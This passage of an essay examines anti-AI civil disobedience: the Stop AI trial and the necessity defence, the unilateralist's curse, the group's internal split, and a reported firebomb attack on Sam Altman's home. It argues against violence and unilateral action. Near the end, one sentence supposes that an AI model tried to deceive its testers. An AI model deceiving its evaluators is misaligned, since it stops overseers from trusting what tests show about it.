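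Trespass with intent to interfere with a business is also one of the offences of which the jury convicted Kaufmyn. Reichstadter's speech through a bullhorn about a "right of necessity" suggests that the protesters may have thought the law allowed their actions. Under *Hsiung*, a defendant who sincerely thought so could raise that mistake as a defence to the trespass charge, though the speech is weaker evidence of good faith than two legal opinions.

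This part of the law is much closer to the belief-relative standard. It still gives defendants a practical reason to check their beliefs, because someone who has asked a lawyer can more easily show her sincerity. But the relevant belief is about what the law permits, not about what AI will do. A successful defence of this kind would show only that she lacked a particular intention, and she might still have done the wrong thing.

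### No adequate legal alternative

If the purpose was to be heard, the sidewalk that the police had offered was an obvious lawful alternative.

Stop AI can reply that hardly anyone listens to people on sidewalks. Before her trial, Kaufmyn and about 20 supporters held a press conference on the steps of City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. After she went to jail, Democracy Now! interviewed her by phone and reporters in Britain and Israel told her story. Breaking the law brought attention that the press conference hadn't. But she was newsworthy because she was the first person jailed for such a protest, and the second will probably get less coverage. Under the instruction, an alternative must also be adequate to prevent the harm, and publicity is only a first step toward preventing it.

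Kaufmyn has since described a lawful alternative. She said the group was turning its attention from AI companies to the city's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to begin with Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, who had once attended her divorce party. San Francisco's supervisors can't impose an international ban on AGI, but padlocking doors wouldn't impose one either.

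Connor Leahy is about as worried as Kaufmyn. He runs the American branch of ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers about superintelligence, and he told Democracy Now! that the main obstacle is a lack of awareness. Most people he speaks to in Congress haven't heard about the risk, he said, and they are often very concerned when they do. If he is right, lobbying had barely begun when Stop AI gave up on it. Activists should make sure the authorities know what they want before claiming that the authorities have refused to act.

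Another possibility is to sue, as four nonprofits did in November 2026, seeking to freeze frontier AI development. A necessity defence depends on the situation when the defendant acted, so a lawsuit filed 21 months after the blockade can't show that Kaufmyn had an adequate alternative in February 2025. But it does show that people who share some of her fears think a court might help. A prosecutor would probably ask anyone who chains a door now why they didn't wait for the ruling.

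She could answer that courts are slow. Kaufmyn's own case, about four misdemeanours that nobody denied, took more than 15 months from arrest to verdict. If extinction may be one to three years away, a lawsuit that takes that long is a poor alternative. But a court can order a temporary halt much faster, and the activist would have to explain why that wouldn't be enough.

The nonprofits may lose, but a loss would not by itself show that the legal alternative had failed and that blockades were justified, because every losing party could make the same argument. A loss on the merits would mean that a judge had considered the nonprofits' argument and rejected it. If the judge instead dismissed the case because courts have no power to decide such questions, activists could fairly say that this route was closed, though elections and legislation would remain.

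Some American judges think legal alternatives are always sufficient. In *United States v. Schoon*, in 1991, a federal appeals court considered protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson because they opposed American aid to El Salvador. The court ruled that necessity is never a defence to indirect civil disobedience, which would include trespassing to protest against AI. It reasoned in part that Congress can always change the policy. On that reasoning, protesters always have a legal alternative, even if they correctly predict that Congress will act too late. The ruling doesn't bind California's own courts, but it shows how demanding the requirement to have no legal alternative can become.

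### When experts may talk about extinction

Russell was also an expert witness that spring in Elon Musk's much more famous federal lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission to develop AI for the good of humanity when it added a profit-making arm. On April 30 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios when he testified for Musk, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

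The subject of danger still came up, SecurityWeek reports, and Russell told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have a large and growing advantage over everyone else. The jury then found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

The ruling doesn't show that courts regard talk of extinction as too speculative, because Musk's was a civil case about how OpenAI's founders had organised and run it. Jurors could decide that without knowing whether AI will kill anyone, and frightening testimony might have distracted them. Within six weeks a jury in San Francisco had heard Russell testify for Kaufmyn. If she was pleading necessity, the danger of AI was part of her defence, so his opinions mattered much more than in Musk's case.

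Courts can therefore avoid ruling on disputed science by treating it as irrelevant. The city of Wichita did much the same when it declined to call experts to rebut Tilson's. A protester who hopes a trial will establish the truth about AI needs a legal question that depends on it, and most trespass charges don't raise one.

### Does scientific consensus help?

Climate protesters have much firmer science than AI protesters, and this has sometimes helped them get a hearing in court. In 2016 Ken Ward broke into a Kinder Morgan site in Washington State and shut off a pipeline that carried oil from Canada's tar sands. He belonged to a group called the Valve Turners, who took similar action in four states. According to Quimbee's *State v. Ward*, he acted because he regarded climate change as an existential threat, believed the time for gradual political change had passed, and had concluded from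 experience that only direct action worked.

The trial judge barred all his evidence of necessity, but the jury still couldn't agree on a verdict. Prosecutors tried him again and won. In April 2019 a Washington appeals court reversed the conviction because he had a constitutional right to present the defence.

Ward's case was stronger than Kaufmyn's in two ways. His belief about the cause of the danger was easy to defend because nearly all scientists agreed with it. He also stopped what he objected to, at least for a while, by closing the valve, whereas the lock on OpenAI's door stopped little or nothing. Even so, the appeals court decided only that Ward could present his argument to a jury. Climate scientists could tell the jurors what burning oil does to the atmosphere, but they couldn't settle whether politics had failed or whether closing one valve would change anything.

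Consensus can matter very little in English law. A person charged with criminal damage has a defence if they honestly believed that the owner would have consented had the owner known about the damage and its circumstances. Under the statute, the belief need not be justified, which makes this one of the clearest examples in criminal law of a standard that depends on the defendant's own belief. Climate protesters argued that the owners of the buildings they damaged would have consented if the owners had understood how serious climate change is.

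In March 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled out this argument. It held that the "circumstances" of the damage don't include the importance of the protester's cause, so evidence about climate change was inadmissible for this defence. The judges didn't need to doubt the science. Parliament had told them not to ask whether a belief was reasonable, so they limited what the belief could be about. Without some limit, anyone could have used the defence if they sincerely believed that the owner would have consented to the damage had he understood the cause.

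This is the symmetry objection again, and English and Californian law treat it differently. A defendant in California can rely on a belief about almost any danger, but the belief must be reasonable, so expert testimony can help. The English defence allows unreasonable beliefs but excludes the protester's cause, so even the best expert testimony would make no difference.

The Tyee's *They Had To Break Law Try Save Humanity* (2024), about the 2023 trial of the Canadian activist Howard Breen, mentions a handful of judges in the United States, Britain and elsewhere who have let climate protesters plead necessity. Kimberley Brownlee's expert report for that trial gave the court a philosopher's opinion in addition to the climate science. Her proposed defence based on deep conviction would avoid some of the problems with necessity, because it depends more on how deeply people hold a belief than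 on whether disaster is imminent.

An AI protester might find this defence attractive. Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail is good evidence of conviction, and she wouldn't have to prove that extinction was imminent. But Brownlee classes the defence as an excuse, so anyone who used it would have to give up Stop AI's claim that its actions were justified. Anti-abortion protesters with equally deep convictions could also use the defence.

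### What the verdict decided

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty and didn't have to explain why. If the jurors considered necessity, her defence would have failed if she fell short on any one of the six items. They may have thought that AI poses no serious danger, or that it could well kill everyone but she should have moved to the sidewalk. Jenkins called the verdict "a resounding message", but nobody can tell from it which of these the jurors believed.

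An acquittal would have been nearly as hard to interpret. If the jurors had thought each of the six items 60% likely to be true, each would have passed the test and Kaufmyn would have gone free. But if the items were independent, the chance that all six were true would be 0.6⁶, or less than 5%. Courts have good practical reasons to work through a defence one item at a time, but a person deciding whether to break the law has to consider how likely her whole argument is to be right.

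The necessity defence also excludes some of the best-known cases of justified disobedience. An Alabama court convicted Rosa Parks, and hardly anyone now thinks the conviction shows that she did wrong. She could not have met the conditions in California's instruction either, since there was no sudden emergency on the bus. Failing to meet those conditions therefore can't show that a blockade was wrong.

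Markus Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University, goes further in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026), suggesting that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt AI development. He cites a theory that disruptive protest forces people to face injustices they would rather ignore. He also quotes the MIT professor Max Tegmark, who finds it farcical that a 69-year-old woman goes to jail for a nonviolent protest while AI executives, who say their products may cause extinction, do not.

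Tegmark has found a real inconsistency. California had a law against sitting in OpenAI's doorway but none against building AGI, and a jury can apply only the laws that exist. This is a good argument for a new law, but it doesn't show that the blockade was likely to produce one. Holdo defends disruption without saying how well founded a protester's belief has to be. The engineer who chains a government agency's doors to speed AI up could also say he is forcing people to face a fact they would rather ignore, that patients die while regulators deliberate.

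Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her after Russell's testimony and made her "disappointed in humans". But the jurors could have believed everything Russell said about AI and still not seen how chaining the door of a closed office would help.

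## The 1979 hydrogen bomb article, and why the most confident person acts first

In February 1979 the editors of The Progressive, a small left-wing magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the US Department of Energy an article about how the hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the article's accuracy. Howard Morland, the freelancer who wrote it, said he had used only unclassified sources. Officials replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The editors said they would publish unless the government promptly got a court order, so it sought one.

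In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) quotes the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, as "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the United States by showing that the country's security depended on open debate, not secrecy. The secretaries of state and defense thought publication would help more countries get the bomb. After reading statements from experts on both sides, Warren concluded that wise and patriotic people could hold "diametrically opposite opinions" on the matter.

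Judge Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, but he thought it might save a medium-sized country some time. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which people could later restore, while wrongly allowing it could result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He proposed a panel of mediators, and when the two sides didn't agree to it, he banned publication of the disputed passages. AI activists also argue from the size of a possible catastrophe, but they do so to defend breaking the law, whereas Warren did so to stop a magazine from acting on its own judgment.

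The ban didn't protect the secret for long. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, recounts that seven newspapers printed a letter in which physicists pointed to published sources of the information. Another printed a letter by a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that revealed the secret. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive published Morland's article in November 1979.

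Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the case to introduce a general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. By their account, perhaps four governments had known how the bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. The secret came out because someone else weighed the same costs and benefits and reached a different answer. They call the problem the unilateralist's curse: when any one of many well-meaning people can do something alone, the person who most overestimates its value tends to do it, so it happens too often. Bostrom and his coauthors don't claim the magazine was wrong, and think it may be too soon to tell.

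Someone who chains a door because of AI is in a similar position. Many people have read the same surveys and share some of the same fears, but almost none of them break the law. The few who do are probably the ones most convinced that it will help, which is a reason to suspect that they have overestimated how much it will.

### How good judgment goes wrong in a crowd

The idea comes from what economists call the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose ten companies bid for the right to drill in an oil field, and each makes an honest estimate of what the oil is worth. Some guess too high and some too low. The company with the highest guess wins and has probably paid too much.

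Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people who want to do good. Imagine *N* people, any of whom could take some action alone. The action has a true value *V* to the world, which nobody knows. Each person sees *V* plus a random error and acts if the result looks positive. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If the action is harmful, a person holds back as long as their error is too small to make it look good, which has probability *F*(−*V*). If the errors are independent, everyone holds back with probability *F*(−*V*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one person acts is

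1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has an 84.1% chance of correctly holding back. The chance that somebody acts anyway rises quickly with the number of people:

| People able to act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

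Nobody in this example is selfish, careless or biased. But the most optimistic of the twenty people decides what happens, and that person's estimate is typically too high by almost 1.9, which is more than enough to make a bad idea look good. If the twenty averaged their estimates instead, they would almost never get the answer wrong.

The same problem doesn't arise when the idea is good. If *V* is +1 and five people can act, the chance that all five wrongly hold back is about one in 10,000.

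The problem reverses when any one person can *stop* something. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the god Baldr could return from the underworld if everything wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed there. If any of twenty people can veto a project that is really worth +1, the chance that at least one will wrongly do so is 96.8%.

### Talking, adjusting and deferring

To correct this, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. When several people want to serve the common good and any one of them could act alone, each should become less willing to act, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

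The simplest option is to talk, because people may come to agree if everyone shares their information and reasons. But they may not know who else could act, and sometimes the dispute is over whether to share the information, as it was with Morland's article. People can also talk at length and still disagree, as Warren's experts did.

Each person can also adjust their own estimate. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than their first guess of the item's value, because winning will mean everyone else guessed lower. Likewise, before acting alone, you can ask how good the action would be if everyone else who could do it had decided against it. This is like moving towards your peers' views, as conciliationists recommend, except that you adjust before hearing from anyone.

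Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the adjustment should be when the true values of possible actions vary around zero as widely as people's errors do. A person deciding alone should act on any positive estimate. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If four people follow that rule when *V* is −1, the chance that someone acts falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. The rule seldom prevents a good action, since there is still a 94% chance that someone acts when *V* is +1.

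Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do this sort of calculation. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, is more hopeful but exposes a complication. Suppose several scientists are each deciding whether to publish the same risky paper. One of them thinks it would do good, then realises that her choice matters only if all the others have stayed silent. If they stayed silent because they thought the paper harmful, she should stay silent too. But if they all reasoned like this, they would stay silent whatever they thought of the paper, so she could learn nothing from their silence and would have to go back to her own judgment.

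The solution is for each scientist who favours publication to publish only some of the time. If 15 scientists are each right 75% of the time, and either mistake would be equally bad, each one who favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper then has about a 43% chance of appearing, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression. A majority vote lowers the chance to below 2%, so asking the other scientists works much better than only reasoning about what they might think.

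The remaining method lets people keep believing that the action is right while the group decides whether to take it. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule for deciding works fairly well. If only the tallest of five people may act, the chance of a mistake when *V* is −1 falls from 57.8% to 15.9%, because only that person can make it. A majority vote lowers the chance to 3.1%.

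Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to institutions that people already accept, such as laws and customs, as long as the problem would disappear if everyone did so. Laws often give a decision to voters, or to a body with special authority, so that no single enthusiast can make it for everyone. When no suitable institution exists, people can create one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to this until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. If people can't create an institution, a person can imagine how everyone able to act would vote, and abide by the likely result.

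This gives people a reason to obey the law that doesn't depend on the law being wise. A protester may know more about AI than the legislators do and still be part of a group whose members would do better overall if they all obeyed. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), which gives an earlier version of the argument, compares it to Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz thinks someone has authority over you if you are more likely to do what you have reason to do by following their directives than by relying on your own judgment.

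The Progressive's editors did much of what this advice recommends. They never stopped believing that they should publish, but they held the article back for months while they fought the ban in court. Other people published the secret anyway. Deference prevents a harmful act only if nearly everyone defers, so a person who defers alone may give up a good deal without preventing it.

### Why a sit-in is a weak case and violence a strong one

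Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, accepts the mathematics but thinks society has often dealt with the problem already. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. The chemist should normally pass it on, even though other researchers might not, because later tests are meant to catch dangerous drugs. Society also benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think will fail. The entrepreneurs may be too optimistic, but a bad product usually fails before it does much harm.

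Something similar is true of a sit-in. Anyone can buy a padlock, so many people might wrongly decide to use one. But the police can cut a chain, and a court can decide what to do with the person who locked it. The curse still applies to acts that people can reverse, because somebody has to spend time and money reversing them, but the harm is small compared with that of releasing the design of a weapon.

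A sit-in also decides very little by itself. The February 2025 blockade could affect AI only through reporters, voters and legislators, any of whom could decide that the protesters were wrong. In the model, by contrast, one person's mistake is enough to cause the bad result. A protest meant only to draw attention leaves the important decision to other people, and may even help them discuss it. Deferring to the law still means protesting from the sidewalk, but the curse adds only a little to the ordinary reasons for staying there.

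The curse would be much stronger if a few people could end work on AGI by blocking doors, as Stop AI claimed in 2024. Any small group could then veto the technology for everyone, and the most pessimistic group would make the decision. This objection doesn't apply to blockades that can't stop AI, but they also do less to reduce the risk. Protesters need to be surer that they are right the more their blockade could achieve without anyone else's agreement.

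The curse is most dangerous for a protest movement when it leads to violence. Nobody can undo a killing, and one person can do lasting damage to thousands of people who would have tried to prevent it. For example, after an anti-abortion activist killed Dr. David Gunn, the FACE Act brought heavier penalties for protesters who had only sat in clinic doorways.

Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, and each has only a one in a thousand chance of wrongly concluding that violence would help. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them reaches that conclusion is

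1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Not everyone who concludes that violence would help will act on it, but sensible members aren't enough to make the movement safe. Even if each member is right 99.9% of the time, recruiting more people like them raises the chance that someone is wrong. The movement needs a rule against violence that members will follow even when they feel sure that this case is an exception. A member who does feel sure should remember that, in a large movement, somebody was likely to feel that way whether or not violence would help.

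### The developer who goes ahead

An AI company that builds a dangerous system while its competitors hold back is also a unilateralist, and it fits the model much better than a person sitting in a doorway. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most in three areas where existing institutions give little protection: small risks of extreme harm, badly regulated activities and new technologies. He wrote in 2016 that future AI would belong to all three. He also warned that a large technology company shouldn't rely on its first impression of whether a product will do good, because it can bring the product to huge numbers of people before regulators respond.

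Suppose five companies could each release a system whose true value is −1, and each judges such systems correctly 84% of the time. There is a 57.8% chance that at least one releases it. The company that does so may be as well-meaning as the others, and its engineers as clever, but their error happens to be the largest. Real companies also have investors and rivals, so the chance is probably higher for them than for the selfless people in the model.

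A company might reply that if it doesn't build the system, somebody less careful will. The company would then be rejecting Bostrom and colleagues' assumption that the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it. It could be right, since a careful developer might make the technology safer. But every company is inclined to think of itself as the careful one, and the company that most overrates its own care will be the most eager to go first.

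The reply also concentrates on the wrong situation. If a competitor is certain to build the same system, one company's restraint may change little. The company's decision matters most when everyone else has stopped. If the others stopped because they thought the system was too dangerous, that is evidence that the company should stop too. Their stopping is weaker evidence if they only ran out of money.

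The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a version of this choice. In 1939 he saw that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormous explosion, and he resolved to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because Germany seemed likely to be working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project, according to Bostrom et al. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. His fear was reasonable in 1939, but leaving the project didn't undo what he had helped start.

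Deferring to the law works badly here because no law forbids OpenAI from building AGI, so the advice restrains the protester but not the company. Bostrom and colleagues notice the same problem between countries. If everyone defers to national law, the country that most favors a dangerous project will allow it, and the rest of the world will face the consequences.

AI developers have nothing like the microbiologists' moratorium, in which the people able to go ahead agreed to wait for a joint decision. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed the July 2026 statement asked the US government to help make a deliberate slowdown possible, which would be a step in that direction. A protester can use the unilateralist's curse to argue that no company should decide alone whether to build AGI, but she then has to accept that no small group of protesters should decide it alone either.

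### Ellsberg, Galileo and the case for acting alone

In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case as an objection to their own principle, and concede that dissidents acting alone have often brought about what people now regard as progress. In their 2013 version, they add that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church, which they call "embarrassing for our argumentation".

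They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 and expected them to do "little harm", is less famous than Galileo. They also say Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the American public, which might have wanted to see the papers even if officials with security clearances did not.

Bostrom and colleagues worry that conformity can help groups that are already powerful. Their example is a criminal cartel that any one of its bosses could destroy by withdrawing, but that survives if each boss defers to the others. Similarly, an AI company employee who discovers a serious danger could find that most colleagues oppose revealing it, perhaps because they own shares in the company. The vote should therefore include some of the people the danger threatens, as well as colleagues. But outsiders can't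 vote sensibly on a secret they haven't seen, and showing it to them would already reveal it. An employee can partly avoid this problem by asking what the public would want if it understood the danger.

Including more people won't always favour disclosure. Ellsberg himself told Morland that the designs of nuclear weapons should stay secret.

Bostrom and colleagues also reply that other pressures may have made people far too reluctant to act alone, so that the curse helped correct a worse problem. If so, removing only the curse could do harm. Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, thinks those pressures are still with us. People who step out of line can lose friends, funding or their freedom, and finding a better way to do anything is already hard. His heroes include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the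 Nazis. He thinks anyone discouraging an action should point to the specific harm it would do instead of appealing to the curse.

But Tubman and Schindler are poor tests of the argument, because the model concerns people who share a goal and disagree about whether some action will advance it. Slaveholders and Nazis did not share Tubman's and Schindler's goals, so their opposition was not evidence that Tubman or Schindler was mistaken. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about Ellsberg's colleagues, some of whom had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers revealed. The AI dispute is closer to the model because hardly anyone on either side wants humanity to die out.

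Hornbein is more convincing about the pressure to conform, at least for sit-ins. Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail. Many people who share her fears may have stayed away because they have children or a job to keep, not because they think blockades do harm. Their absence is therefore weaker evidence against the blockade than it would be in the model. Critics' open statements that Stop AI's tactics would discredit the cause are much stronger evidence against it.

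AI companies face the opposite pressure, because a company that moves first can attract customers and investors that a slower one may lose. Hornbein's argument therefore supports the protesters' case more than the companies'. He also considers altruists who act alone a minor factor in the spread of weapons technology, which is hard to reconcile with the story of The Progressive. Idealists did help to give away the secret of the hydrogen bomb, although the article may have done no harm, since experts dispute whether any country has developed such a bomb since 1979.

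Another commenter thinks the past is a poor guide because modern technology can do permanent damage. A sceptic replies that people in every age have feared new inventions, and humanity has survived so far. That record is some comfort about ordinary inventions, but it is weak evidence about one that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record the failure.

### When people share the same mistake

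The model's percentages depend on people making independent errors, which real people seldom do. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say that allowing for it would make the model far more complicated.

Shared errors weaken the curse. If twenty people all made the same error, they would behave like one person, and the chance of a harmful act with *V* at −1 would fall from 96.8% to 15.9%. If half of the variance in each person's error came from a shared source, the chance would be about 65%.

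But shared errors also weaken the remedies. Twenty people with independent errors who average their estimates will almost never approve an action with a value of −1. If half the variance in their errors is shared, they will approve it about 8% of the time, and adding a thousand more people with the same error would barely help. If they all start out too optimistic, discussion may only make them more confident.

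A commenter on Hornbein's essay explains how this can make a majority misleading. Suppose 90% of a population takes its opinion from one guru, while the other 10% follow many different teachers who all think the guru is wrong. The guru would win a simple vote, even though the 90% have contributed only one opinion between them and the minority have reached theirs by several routes. The commenter's advice is "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally": people should work out their own views, so that their agreement means something, and then decide important actions together.

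Both sides in the AI dispute can use this argument. A protester can say that the employees of a few AI companies aren't independent judges, and a company can say the same about activists who met because they were already afraid. So a protester who wants to know whether a blockade is a good idea will learn little from asking the people who plan to join it. Before she starts preparing, she would do better to ask people who fear AI as much as she does but came to that fear some other way.

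## The split inside Stop AI, and who is most willing to break the law

Stop AI exists because PauseAI, a larger group, refused to break the law. Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), they bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI doesn't allow. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out." They started their own group in 2024.

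Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* (2025) cites a count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers at Stop AI. In October 2025 the members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did.

The account of what happened next comes largely from Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn. They say that at a planning meeting on November 16, Kirchner argued with the others about the wording of some publicity and left. Hall says that Kirchner came to him that evening and demanded access to the group's money, and that when he refused, Kirchner punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn didn't see this, but she went to the hospital with Hall. Hall says Kirchner was apologetic the next morning but also told him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

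Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and members told the police they were worried about what he might do. On November 21 he missed a court hearing over the February blockade, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members found his apartment unlocked and empty, called the police again and warned the major AI companies. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. Callers told the police that day that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, but Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat.

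Goldman reported in April 2026 that Kirchner was still missing. No court has tested the allegations against him, and some have become more serious as people repeated them. City Journal wrote that he had wanted the group's money to buy a weapon. In its own statement, Stop AI said only that his behaviour made Hall afraid he might get one.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire at a gate and injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building.

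Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. They allege that he had come to kill Altman and was carrying a document calling for the killing of AI executives (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). According to court filings, he also wrote of "impending extinction" (Newsday, 2026). He pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson.

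Diamond Ward, the public defender for the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, called the case "a property crime at best", while the District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the evidence showed an intent to murder (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026)). In denying him bail, the judge found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, but accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill, according to Courthouse News. In June the police were looking into whether anyone had helped him but had not identified anyone (Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026)). In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)). The judge set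 a preliminary hearing for August 19.

Moreno-Gama had contact with both groups. PauseAI says he joined its public Discord server two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. One, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI says he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped using the forum. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

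His writings suggest that he shared the activists' main fear. But if his lawyer is right about the psychosis, his case is very weak evidence of how that fear affects people who are mentally well.

### Who volunteers for arrest

Before chaining a door, a person who fears AI might consider how likely catastrophe is, how much the protest would help and how much an arrest would harm her. Those who go through with it will tend to think the danger is great, expect the protest to work and have little to lose from an arrest. Because of this self-selection, protesters would probably have higher extinction estimates than other worried people even if they had never met one another.

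The effect can be very large. Imagine 20,000 people who have thought about AI. Most put the risk of extinction at 5%, some at 30% and a few at 95%, for an average of 13%. Suppose that 0.1% of the least worried group would volunteer for arrest, compared with 2% of the middle group and 20% of the most worried. Suppose also that 10% of the least worried take a job at an AI company, compared with 3% of the middle group and 0.5% of the most worried.

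| Extinction estimate | Everyone | Volunteer for arrest | Work for an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16,000 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 60 | 90 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| **Average estimate** | **13%** | **76%** | **7%** |

The numbers are invented, but they show that two groups drawn from the same population can end up with averages of 76% and 7% without anyone changing their mind.

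Believing that extinction is imminent strengthens self-selection because it makes a blockade seem more beneficial and an arrest less harmful. In a podcast in October 2024, Kirchner said that if we were all going to be dead soon, "your criminal record doesn't matter". A record can make job applications awkward for decades, but someone who expects to live only three more years has less reason to worry about that.

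People can also have little to lose for reasons unrelated to AI. Kaufmyn had already retired from teaching, so a conviction probably threatened her livelihood less than it would a young engineer's. We therefore can't tell from her willingness to serve a sentence how likely she thinks extinction is.

In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Roughly a quarter of the accepted applicants withdrew before it began. McAdam found that they had been about as committed to the cause as those who went, but the people who went had more experience of activism, belonged to more organisations and had closer ties to other volunteers. If AI protest works the same way, strong belief may lead people to consider getting arrested, but their friends determine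 whether they turn up.

There is almost no data on AI protesters. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) quotes a description of disillusioned young people who leave their careers for think tanks, nonprofits and protest groups, but that is a journalist's impression. A useful survey would compare the extinction estimates of protesters who get arrested with those of supporters who protest legally. It would have plenty of potential respondents, such as the 13 students police removed from OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

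### What selection can't show

None of this shows that the protesters are wrong. People who buy flood insurance probably think floods are more likely than their neighbours do. That belief explains why they bought it, but we can't infer from it how high the river will rise. Some of them may have bought it because they have seen water in the cellar.

Selection does make the protesters' agreement with one another much weaker evidence that they are right. Among thousands of people who have thought about AI, a few would probably be 95% sure of catastrophe whatever the true risk, and a group that attracts those few will be full of people who are that sure. An outsider learns almost nothing about AI from their agreement and has to look at their reasons instead.

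The same is true of AI company staff. Someone who thinks AGI will kill everyone is unlikely to apply for a job building it, so a company will tend to hire people who think the risk is small or manageable. This is a different problem from salaries biasing people's judgment. Even if an engineer is honest and held her opinion long before anyone paid her, her colleagues' agreement is weak evidence that AI is safe.

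Departures add to the effect. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill humanity, according to IBTimes UK's *100 Million Views* (2026). When a very worried person resigns, the average estimate among the remaining staff falls, even though none of them has learned anything reassuring. In a protest group, by contrast, a member who decides that the danger is exaggerated will probably stop coming to meetings, which raises the average estimate among those who remain.

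Some people join AI companies to do safety research because they are frightened of AI. Evan Hubinger, for one, has stayed at Anthropic despite his high extinction estimate. So the staff of an AI company probably include both unusually hopeful people and some unusually fearful ones, and a company-wide average would hide this.

Staff also see evidence that protesters don't see. If an engineer reports that a model tried to deceive its testers, her reasons for taking the job hardly matter. Selection is a reason to discount how many people in a group share an opinion, but not what they have observed.

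### What talking does to a group

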